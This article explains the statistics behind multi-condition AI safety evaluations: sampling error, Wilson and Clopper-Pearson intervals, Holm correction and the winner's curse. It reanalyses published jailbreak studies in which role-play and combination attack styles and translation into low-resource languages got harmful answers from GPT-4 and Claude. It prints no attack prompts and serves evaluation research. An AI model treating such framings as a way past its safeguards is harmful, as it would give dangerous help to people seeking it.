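# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in safety evaluations across many languages, encodings and framings

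## How a many-condition safety test works and where chance enters

A safety evaluation measures how a language model responds to requests it should decline, such as requests for help with a violent crime. Many evaluations present the same requests in several versions, called conditions, which might be in English or another language, in plain text or an encoding, and as a bare question or inside a role-play. The usual purpose is to compare conditions. If a model declines 98 of 100 harmful requests in English and 90 of the same 100 in Zulu, the evaluators want to know whether its safety training works less well in Zulu or whether the eight extra failures are due to chance. The answer depends on how many requests they used, how rare failures are, and how many other languages they looked at before singling out Zulu.

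### From requests to rates

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. The team started with 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. To get a baseline, they gave the seeds as plain requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They then rewrote the seeds using known jailbreak techniques, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards, and gave the rewritten versions to the same models. A panel of language models labelled each response as safe or as a violation, and the team checked these labels against human ones.

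Counting the labels in each condition gives its rate of unsafe responses. Across all eight models and the eleven techniques in the analysis, this rate rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

Safety tests report two kinds of rate. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The two may not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted the responses of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, into three groups: 83.1% refused, 5.9% complied and 10.9% gave limited information with caveats. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would give a failure rate of 16.9%, almost three times the share of full compliance.

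Either rate is calculated from the requests that somebody happened to use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this observed rate from what evaluators want to know, the attack success probability, which is the chance that an attack of a stated kind succeeds on a request from a stated range. In the paper's example, one jailbreak method scores 65% and another 40%. The first method did better in that experiment, but the inference that it works better in general can be wrong.

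### Why a second run gives different numbers

The choice of requests is the most obvious source of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions, a "super-population". The test score is a noisy estimate of the average over the whole pool, which is the quantity of interest. For a safety test, the pool would be all the requests for harmful help that people might make in that condition. Another team could draw a different 100 requests from the same pool and get a different rate from the same model.

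This is an idealisation, because evaluators write or select their requests. Maple and colleagues, for example, chose their seeds by screening them on several models and then having people review them. Miller's statistics account for chance variation in a random draw, but not for a hand-picked set that has too many easy or hard requests.

The model's own randomness is another source of chance. A language model usually picks each next word at random, with likelier words picked more often, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four small models, twenty times each, under different settings of temperature (the parameter that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts changed label at least once. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, 5–12%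 changed label across five runs. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding in the hardware and partly to the judge.

Miller's framework keeps these two sources apart. With one answer to each of *n* requests, the variance of the average score is

(variance between requests + average variance within a request) / *n*.

Adding requests shrinks both variance terms, while collecting more answers per request shrinks only the within-request term. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Asking the same 24 requests a thousand times would still leave the variance that comes from having only 24 requests.

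Judges also make errors, and these may not average out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit against 6,442 human-verified samples, found that standard automated judges significantly overestimate attack success. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, on 141 safety items, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Testing more requests does not correct the bias of a judge that is too strict.

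### How large sampling error is

Sampling error is the part of the difference between an observed rate and the true rate that comes from having only a limited sample. It is usually measured by the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of this error. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent requests with one answer each, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% and evaluators send it 100 requests. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily produce an observed rate of 3% or 7%. Now suppose the true rate is 5% in both Thai and Swahili, and evaluators send 100 separate requests in each language. Both observed rates vary by chance, so the standard error of the gap between them is larger, about 3.1 points. The two rates will differ by three points or more in about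 four tests out of ten, and by five points or more in about one in seven, although the model is equally safe in both languages.

Using the same requests in every language usually makes comparisons between languages more precise. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and the noise this adds partly cancels when both languages get the same requests. But translating 100 requests into ten languages does not produce 1,000 independent requests. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. The standard error of the overall score was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent, and 1.62 points when the translations of each problem were treated as one group.

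### Intervals, p-values and power

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range around the observed rate. With five failures in 100 requests, the simplest formula gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%, and methods better suited to rare events give about 2% to 11%. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times with fresh requests and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

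A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. If the model fails on 5 of 100 requests in Thai and 12 of 100 in Swahili, the usual test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08. This means that if the languages were truly equal, about 8% of tests would still show a gap of seven points or more in either direction. The probability that the languages are equal is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible a gap was beforehand.

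By convention, researchers call a gap "significant" when its p-value falls below 0.05. If there is no real gap, they still have a 5% chance of declaring one, which is called a false alarm.

The opposite mistake is to miss a gap that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size, and researchers often treat 80% as the minimum for a sound experiment. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A test with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 detects it only about 30% of the time.

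Safety tests with small samples can miss real differences between languages. If a model's true failure rate is 5% in Thai and 10% in Swahili, a test with 100 separate requests in each language will find a significant difference only about one time in four. Finding no significant difference in such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the model is equally safe in both languages.

Low power also distorts the gaps that reach significance. In the same example, the true gap is five points, but the observed gap generally has to be seven or eight points to be significant, so nearly every significant result overstates the problem. Card and colleagues warn about this exaggeration and add that a small test can even show a difference in the wrong direction.

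### Twenty tests at once

All of this concerns one comparison that the evaluators chose in advance, but a test with many conditions produces dozens. If there is no true gap anywhere and the evaluators run twenty independent tests at the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of finding no significant gap. The chance that all twenty find none is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

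Real comparisons are rarely independent, because the conditions share requests and often share one English baseline. This dependence changes the 64% chance of at least one false alarm, but not the expected number of false alarms, which is still one across twenty tests (20 × 0.05). The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly. Twelve languages give eleven comparisons with English but 66 pairs. In the MLCommons benchmark, eight models, eleven techniques and eleven kinds of harm make 968 combinations, each with at most 24 different seeds. Statistical correction procedures require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, which lowers the power of each test.

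Looking for the largest gap and then testing it is also a form of multiple comparison, even if only one p-value appears in the write-up. If twelve languages have the same true failure rate of 5% and each is tested with 100 separate requests, there is about an 81% chance that the worst language shows a failure rate of 8% or more, and a 78% chance that the best shows 2% or less. A bar chart of the results would look like a ranking, even though the differences are due to chance.

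### Why safety tests are hard cases

Failures are rare in a well-trained model, so each request gives little information about the failure rate. A model that fails on 1% of requests has a 37% chance of completing 100 requests without a failure. In Messing's safety data, 94% of items were plainly safe and the variance came from the other 6%, where judges disagreed, so a few borderline responses can determine how two conditions compare.

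Using more requests would help, but requests are expensive in this field. To detect the gap between 5% and 10% with 80% power, evaluators would need more than 400 requests per language instead of 100. In twelve languages that is about 5,000 texts, and someone who reads each language has to check that the translations keep the requests' meaning. It is also harder to find people who can tell a harmful answer from a useless one in Zulu than in English.

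For many purposes, the average score is the wrong measure, since a person looking for harmful help can choose the language in which the model is weakest. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) make this case in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, using published harmlessness scores for four models in ten languages. ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.56, but scored 62.6 in its worst language. PaLM-2, a Google model, averaged 82.17 and never scored below 70.1. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.32 and scored 18.4 in Bengali.

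The worst case does matter more than the average, and a collapse like Vicuna's in Bengali is far too large to be luck unless the sample was tiny. But the worst of ten noisy scores tends to be worse than the true worst, just as one of the twelve identical languages above looked bad by chance. Chance affects the worst score more than the average, so the comparison between ChatGPT's worst score of 62.6 and PaLM-2's 70.1 is harder to trust than the comparison of their averages.

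### How evaluators came to these questions

Natural language processing researchers paid little attention to power before 2020, when Card and colleagues reviewed published comparisons and estimated that only 46% of the improvements they examined had adequate power. Among experiments that relied on human ratings, 69% used 100 items or fewer. In 2024, Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the argument to large language models. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes 969 questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains to developers in plainer terms that a score should reflect skill and not the "luck of the draw".

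Later work has mostly refined how uncertainty is estimated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much noise comes from the questions and how much from randomness in the model's answers. On a set of 164 coding problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over several answers cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. *New Report*, which introduces the February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider range of similar questions, a distinction that bears directly on safety claims. Intervals are larger for the wider range, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not beyond it.

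Chouldechova and colleagues worry less about sampling error than about validity, meaning whether the numbers measure the same thing. Error bars don't make two attack success rates comparable if the rates use different definitions of success. That objection seems right, but tests whose definitions match still have just as much sampling error.

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but that adoption is uneven. For example, the safety paper *Mind the GAP* (2026) lists its planned comparisons, corrects for their number and states the smallest gap it could detect. Another safety paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), compares seven models on 250 responses each and finds significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs. It applies no correction because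 the work is exploratory. If all seven models were equally safe, chance would produce about one significant pair out of 21, so most of the 14 differences are probably real, but the uncorrected results don't show which ones might be due to chance.

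## Many attack styles on a few dozen prompts: GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

In the spring of 2023, people were trading jailbreaks on social media, but nobody had compared them systematically. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested the same harmful requests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Each request came in thirty versions, the plain request as a control and 29 attack styles. Newer models have replaced all three, so the reported rates are out of date. The design is still worth studying because it tests many conditions on few prompts and searches for the strongest attack, which makes it easy to mistake chance for a real difference between attacks. It also includes a second round of testing that guards against this mistake.

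### Two rounds of testing

The first round used 32 prompts. Sixteen were the full set of harmful examples in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The team adapted the other sixteen from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, choosing them to cover all 17 kinds of harm in that collection. The models ran at temperature zero, and the researchers sent the queries in random order within a few days to limit the effect of any model updates during the test. They labelled every response by hand as a refusal, as harmful and on topic, or as unclear.

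On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the style that worked best on GPT-4 produced harmful answers to 3% of prompts and no refusals. Responses to the other 97% were labeled "unclear", mostly because the model could not make sense of the request. The low attack success rate is therefore a sign of weak ability and little evidence of safety.

The second round used 317 new prompts and the three styles with the highest success rate on either GPT-4 or Claude. GPT-4 wrote 500 candidate prompts, and 338 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. They then removed every prompt that GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked plainly, which left the 317. The team used none of these to design attacks and did not look at them until they had collected the data. The cost of queries and labelling limited this round to three styles; across both rounds the team labelled about 5,500 responses.

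With 32 prompts, each prompt is worth about three percentage points. The best style on GPT-4 scored 94%, or 30 prompts. In another comparison, one style scored 22% (seven prompts) and a deliberately weakened version of it scored 6% (two prompts). Wei and colleagues took this as support for their account of why the style works, but the difference is only five prompts.

After finding a typo in one condition, the researchers reran a whole group of related conditions on the two GPT models, and no count of harmful answers changed by more than one. The models' own randomness therefore added little noise, which leaves the choice of 32 prompts as the larger source of uncertainty.

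### Three intervals for 32 prompts

Three formulas for a confidence interval around a rate are common. In each, *x* is the number of harmful answers, *n* is the number of prompts and p̂ = *x*/*n* is the observed rate. The number 1.96 appears because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

The textbook formula, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*).

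The Wald interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead of the unknown true rate. This does little harm when the rate is near 50%, but if the observed rate is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

Edwin Wilson proposed a different approach in 1927. His interval contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. That means solving (p̂ − *p*)² = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, a quadratic equation whose two solutions are

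(*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96/(*n* + 3.84) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96).

The centre of the Wilson interval is the rate evaluators would get if they added about two harmful and two safe answers to their data. This pulls the centre away from 0% and 100%, and the interval never has zero width.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which *x* or more harmful answers would turn up 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which *x* or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time.

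Applied to 32 prompts, the three formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Harmful answers | Observed rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 10.7% | 0% to 10.9% |
| 1 of 32 | 3.1% | −2.9% to 9.2% | 0.6% to 15.7% | 0.1% to 16.2% |
| 16 of 32 | 50% | 32.7% to 67.3% | 33.6% to 66.4% | 31.9% to 68.1% |

At 16 failures out of 32, the three formulas give similar intervals. At one failure, the Wald interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is 9%, compared with 16% for the other two. At zero failures, the Wald interval contains only 0%, which would mean that the model never fails.

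The last error is in the published results. On Claude, the role-play style called AIM produced no harmful answers to the 317 new prompts, and the table reports this as "0.00 ± 0.00". The Wilson interval for 0 out of 317 runs up to about 1.2%, which is still a very low rate. The table's other intervals, for rates between 86% and 93%, are sound because 317 prompts are enough for the textbook formula when the rate is not too close to 0% or 100%.

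Wei and colleagues also counted how often at least one of 28 attack styles worked on a given prompt, which approximates an attacker who keeps trying. At least one style worked on all 32 prompts for each of the three models. The Wilson interval is 89% to 100%, so the data are still consistent with an attacker who fails on one request in ten.

Wilson intervals are now common in safety work. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, uses them for its rates of unsafe responses. One of these rates covers only the requests that the model answered, so its *n* is the number of answered requests. If a model answers only ten of 32 prompts and none of the answers is unsafe, the upper limit is about 28%, whereas using all 32 prompts as *n* would give 10.7%.

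### What a clean score rules out

Thirteen of the 29 conditions that the team ran on Claude, including the plain requests, produced no harmful answer to any of the 32 prompts. With so few prompts, this is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 5%, a test with 32 prompts would produce no harmful answers 19% of the time. At a true rate of 11%, which is roughly the upper limit of a 95% interval, this would still happen about 2.4% of the time.

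If *n* trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*.

For 32 prompts the rule of three gives an upper limit of 9.4%, lower than the 10.9% from the Clopper-Pearson interval. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, since a rate can't fall below zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 3.7. Evaluators can use either figure if they say which. For 317 prompts the rule of three gives just under 1%.

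*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It notes that regulators expect companies to apply the rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, and that the rule works for subgroups such as age bands. In a jailbreak study, the equivalent of a subgroup is a single attack style or kind of harm, where *n* is much smaller than the total number of prompts.

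The guide also warns that, after a small trial, the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The figure of 3/*n* is an upper limit, so an evaluation that reports "up to 9%" after 32 clean prompts has not found a 9% failure rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm before doing any arithmetic. For a language model, that means asking whether the judge would have recognised a harmful answer.

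Better formulas can't supply the missing information either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper-Pearson intervals at the 99% level to outputs sampled from a model. If the sample contains no harmful output, the lower limit on the harmful output rate is zero, and raising it above zero takes an extremely large sample when the true rate is small. A test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that rarely does.

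### How often the textbook interval misses

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate, and this can fall short of the stated 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage for the sample sizes that small, specialised benchmarks use. The Wald interval depends on the CLT, or central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The paper is a position paper arguing for a change of practice, and it appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

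In the simulation, the researchers drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total. They then computed several kinds of interval for each benchmark and, since they knew the true rate, counted how many of the intervals contained it.

With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval (the Wald interval) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks. The 92.5% is an average over all rates between 0 and 1, and the formula is least accurate near the ends, where safety results tend to lie. For a model with a true failure rate of 5% tested on 32 prompts, exact calculation shows that the Wald interval contains the true rate only 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses are tests with no observed failures, where the interval runs from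 zero to zero. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 98% of the time in the same case.

The bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also did badly. If the data contain no failures, no resample can either, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. The Clopper-Pearson interval never falls short of its stated coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

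For a single rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts with all true rates equally plausible and updates on the data. For *x* failures in *n* prompts, this gives a Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*) distribution, a standard curve from 0 to 1, and the interval is its middle 95%. For zero failures in 32 prompts, it runs from 0.1% to 10.6%, almost the same as Wilson's. Either method takes a line or two of code.

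The case for Bayesian methods is stronger when the data have more structure. In simulations where questions came in related groups, the textbook formula still failed on small samples after being adjusted for the grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached its stated coverage at every sample size. The textbook formula failed in similar ways when comparing two models. This matters for jailbreak tests because the 32 prompts include two about self-harm and two asking for offensive jokes, which are unlikely to be fully independent.

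Bowyer and colleagues agree that the textbook formula works well enough when its assumptions hold, but they note that nobody can easily tell beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough, and that the alternatives take almost no extra effort and do no worse on large samples. Bayesian results do depend on the starting assumption. In their checks, Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples when the true rates clustered in one region, though the problem faded as data accumulated. Safety failure rates cluster near zero, so a "flat" starting assumption would probably produce overly cautious intervals.

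### Why the best of thirty looks better than it is

Wei and colleagues were looking for the strongest styles, and the highest observed success rate tends to overestimate the true one even when each style's interval is correct. Suppose thirty styles all had a true success rate of 50%, and each style's results on the 32 prompts were independent of the others'. The standard error of each observed rate would be 8.8 points, and the highest of thirty such rates lies on average about two standard errors above the true rate. The best-scoring style would be expected to show 68%, although it is no better than the rest.

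A confidence interval around the best style's score does not fix this. The 95% Wilson interval for 22 successes out of 32 runs from 51% to 82%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. In about 53% of such imaginary studies, at least one style would score 22 or more, so the best style's interval would lie entirely above the true rate. The interval has its stated coverage for a style that somebody picks before seeing the data, but not for one picked because it scored highest.

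Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that geneticists and clinical trialists know the effect well, while builders of language-model leaderboards have largely ignored it. It also notes that keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent the bias. Private questions stop models from training on the answers, but the bias comes from sampling noise, which any finite set of questions has.

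More prompts reduce the bias. With 317 prompts per style, the best of thirty identical styles would be expected to show about 56%. More conditions increase the bias, though slowly, from about 1.5 standard errors for ten conditions to 2.5 for a hundred. Correlation between the styles' results reduces it. The 68% is close to a worst case because all styles in a jailbreak study use the same requests, so part of the luck is common to all thirty and does not raise any one above the others.

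Testing the winning style on new prompts removes the bias. A style's score in the first round is its true rate plus some luck, and choosing the highest score tends to choose a style with good luck. Luck on the new prompts is independent of that choice, so the winner's expected score in the second round is its true rate, which is 50% in the imaginary study. This holds however many styles the first round included, so the second round needs no correction for the other 27.

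For the second score to be unbiased, the new prompts must play no part in choosing the style, and evaluators must report the score whatever it is. If they test three finalists and present the best score as the main result, a little of the bias returns, though it would be under two points with 317 prompts and true rates near 86%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect outside safety testing, in systems that repeatedly propose new versions of themselves, score them on a small set of questions and keep the better ones. After 19 rounds, gains measured on the selection questions exceeded gains on 300 held-out questions by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest selection sets in the comparison and 1.8 with the largest. Pulling each measured gain towards the average of its round removed most of this bias without any new questions, although errors of several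 points remained in some settings.

Evaluators who can't get a second set can use a similar method from *SOTA or Luck?*, which repeatedly draws smaller samples of the benchmark's tasks and ranks the models on each. It uses the changes in ranking to estimate how much selection raises the top score, then subtracts that estimate. It also reports how often each model takes each rank, which would be useful to add to a table of thirty attack styles.

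### Did the top three hold up?

The three styles that Wei and colleagues took into the second round were AIM and two combinations of simpler attacks. Their shares of harmful answers in the two rounds were:

| Style | GPT-4, 32 prompts | GPT-4, 317 prompts | Claude v1.3, 32 prompts | Claude v1.3, 317 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| combination_3 | 94% | 93% | 81% | 87% |
| combination_2 | 69% | 86% | 84% | 89% |
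| AIM | 75% | 86% | 0% | 0% |

In the second round, the overall winner's rate went from 94% to 93%, and the other rates above zero all rose. Selection bias should have lowered these rates, so at first sight there was none.

One reason is that the styles' success rates on GPT-4 ranged from 0% to 94%, a far wider spread than chance could produce with 32 prompts, and the winner led the runner-up by six prompts. Luck matters most when the top styles are close, as second and third place were on GPT-4. AIM led the third-place style by two prompts in the first round and tied with it in the second.

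The rises need a different explanation. For combination_2 on GPT-4, the rate rose from 22 of 32 to about 273 of 317, and the usual test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. Wei and colleagues call the rates "largely similar" across the two sets, which is true of most of the table but not this row. The rise is more likely due to the second set being easier to attack than to luck. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models on the kinds of requests in the first set, while GPT-4 wrote the second set, using the first 32 prompts as examples.

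If the new prompts were easier, they may have hidden some selection bias. Suppose that luck made a style's 75% success rate five points too high and that the new prompts were 16 points easier. The second round would then show 86%, as it did for AIM. The held-out test supports the main claim, that these styles work on a large majority of harmful requests and were not lucky finds, but it can't measure how much the first round overstated their success rates. Measuring that would have required collecting all the prompts from the same sources and splitting them at random into one set for choosing styles and another for confirming them.

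The team removed from the second set every prompt that either model answered when asked plainly, so the success rate for plain requests on the remaining 317 is zero by construction. The true rate is probably a little higher, because a model's answers can change between runs. This underestimate makes no practical difference when attack success is near 90%, but it could account for most of the finding in a study looking for a rise of two or three points over plain requests.

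The other styles had no second round of testing, so the only evidence that a style scoring 34% on GPT-4 is stronger than one scoring 22% is that it succeeded on 11 prompts rather than seven.

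## GPT-4 in twelve languages: which gaps with English exceed chance

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) compared fewer conditions than Wei and colleagues had earlier that year, but used many more requests in each. It put all 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a popular set of test requests, to GPT-4 in English and twelve other languages. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to fewer than 1% of the English requests and to 53% of the Zulu ones.

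The 2023 result is out of date. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that translating a single request no longer worked on the later commercial models they tested, although longer conversations still produced harmful answers. The 2023 study is still useful for learning the statistics, because it gives full results for every language and its gaps with English range from obvious to doubtful.

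The team used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature zero. They translated the requests by machine, translated the answers back into English, and sorted them by hand into the same three groups that Wei and colleagues used. An answer counted as harmful if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or offered at least one step towards it. Nonsense or a misreading of the request counted as unclear.

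The paper gives only percentages, but with 520 requests each percentage matches only one possible number of harmful answers. English's 0.96% is five and Mandarin's 2.69% is fourteen. These counts are enough to run a statistical test.

### Fisher's exact test

The usual test for two proportions relies on the same bell-curve approximation as the Wald interval, and that approximation works poorly when one of the counts is five. For Mandarin against English, the test gives a p-value of 0.037, below the conventional 0.05 threshold. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities without the approximation, gives 0.061, above the threshold.

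Arabic is a good example of how the exact test works. GPT-4 gave 19 harmful answers in Arabic and five in English, 24 in total. Suppose that language makes no difference, and take the total of 24 as given. Then chance decides only how many of the 24 land among the 520 English responses and how many among the 520 Arabic ones. The probability that exactly *x* land in English is

C(520, *x*) × C(520, 24 − *x*) / C(1040, 24),

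where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up this probability for *x* = 0 to 5 gives 0.0030. A split at least as lopsided the other way, with five or fewer in Arabic, has the same probability because both languages have 520 responses. The two-sided p-value is the sum, 0.0060.

Counting differences in both directions is right here, because a model can also do better in another language than in English. GPT-4 did so in Italian in this study, and a 2026 evaluation found that some models fail most often in English.

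The table gives the counts and the Fisher p-value for each language. Its last column is the threshold for the Holm correction, explained below.

| Language | Text available for training | Harmful answers out of 520 | Rate | p-value against English | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 5 | 0.96% | | |
| Italian | high | 3 | 0.58% | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Ukrainian | mid | 12 | 2.31% | 0.14 | 0.025 |
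| Mandarin | high | 14 | 2.69% | 0.061 | 0.0167 |
| Arabic | high | 19 | 3.65% | 0.0060 | 0.0125 |
| Hindi | high | 34 | 6.54% | below 0.00001 | 0.0100 |
| Hebrew | mid | 37 | 7.12% | below 0.00001 | 0.0083 |
| Thai | mid | 54 | 10.38% | below 0.00001 | 0.0071 |
| Bengali | mid | 69 | 13.27% | below 0.00001 | 0.0063 |
| Guarani | low | 83 | 15.96% | below 0.00001 | 0.0056 |
| Hmong | low | 150 | 28.85% | below 0.00001 | 0.0050 |
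| Scots Gaelic | low | 224 | 43.08% | below 0.00001 | 0.0045 |
| Zulu | low | 276 | 53.08% | below 0.00001 | 0.0042 |

Eight of the twelve gaps are far too large to be due to chance, including those for all four low-resource languages, so the paper's main claim does not depend on statistical details. Italian and Ukrainian cannot be distinguished from English on these counts. It is harder to tell whether the gaps for Arabic and Mandarin exceed chance.

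### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, so with twelve tests a p-value must fall below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so twelve tests with a false-positive risk of about 0.42% each have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%.

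That argument holds even when the tests are not independent, as here, where all twelve comparisons share the same English baseline of five harmful answers out of 520. The 95% Wilson interval for that baseline rate is 0.4% to 2.2%. If the English count was low by chance, all twelve gaps look too large.

Arabic's p-value of 0.0060 misses the Bonferroni threshold. Its gap passes a correction that Sture Holm published in 1979, which offers the same protection with more power. It works as follows:

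1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Declare the gaps before it real, and neither that gap nor any after it.

The eight languages from Zulu to Hindi pass easily. Arabic comes ninth and passes its threshold of 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Mandarin comes tenth and fails, with a p-value of 0.061 against a threshold of 0.0167. Holm's procedure stops at the first failure, so it also excludes Ukrainian and Italian, which would miss their own thresholds anyway.

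The looser thresholds do not raise the risk of a false alarm above 5%. Suppose that four of the twelve languages truly match English. If the procedure wrongly declares any of them different, only the eight real gaps can have come before the first such error, so at least four tests were left and the threshold was at most 0.05/4. The probability that any of the four matching languages gets a p-value that low is at most 4 × 0.05/4, which is 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of real gaps.

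*Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data*, a guide for medical researchers, describes Holm's method as the most widely recommended correction of this kind and says it works with any test that produces a p-value. Every gap that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and Holm sometimes adds others, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler to explain. A third approach, which controls the false discovery rate, is less strict than both.

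The Arabic result is fragile even with Holm's correction. If the annotators had labeled one more English answer harmful, the p-value would have been 0.0135 and Arabic would have failed. With one fewer, Arabic would have passed Bonferroni too. Because the significance of this 2.7-point gap depends on one label, it is worth testing again with new requests.

### Which tests belong to the family

Whether the gap between Arabic and English is significant under Holm's correction also depends on which comparisons evaluators correct together. If Yong and colleagues had tested only the four high-resource translations, Bonferroni's threshold would have been 0.0125, and the gap would have been significant. If they had compared all 78 pairs of languages, it would not have been significant even under Holm's correction.

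*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for comparing evaluation results, gives an example of how to choose which comparisons to correct for. It reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Leaderboard readers tend to notice the eight gaps between neighbours, but ranking nine models implies all 36 pairwise comparisons, so the paper applied the Holm correction to all 36. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, including a 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

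By the same reasoning, the family should include every comparison from which the evaluators draw a conclusion. The claim that GPT-4 is less safe in other languages than in English involves twelve tests. But Yong and colleagues also compare the other languages with each other, and say that Hindi, Thai and Bengali have "substantially higher" success rates than the rest of the high- and mid-resource languages. Hebrew, which they leave out of that group, had 37 harmful answers to Hindi's 34. The p-value for that difference is about 0.8, so the data give no reason to single out Hindi over Hebrew.

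### Refusals give a different answer

The tests so far count harmful answers. Counting refusals instead changes the result for two languages. GPT-4 refused all but 5 of the 520 requests in English and all but 21 in each of Mandarin and Ukrainian. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.002 for each language against English, which is significant after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

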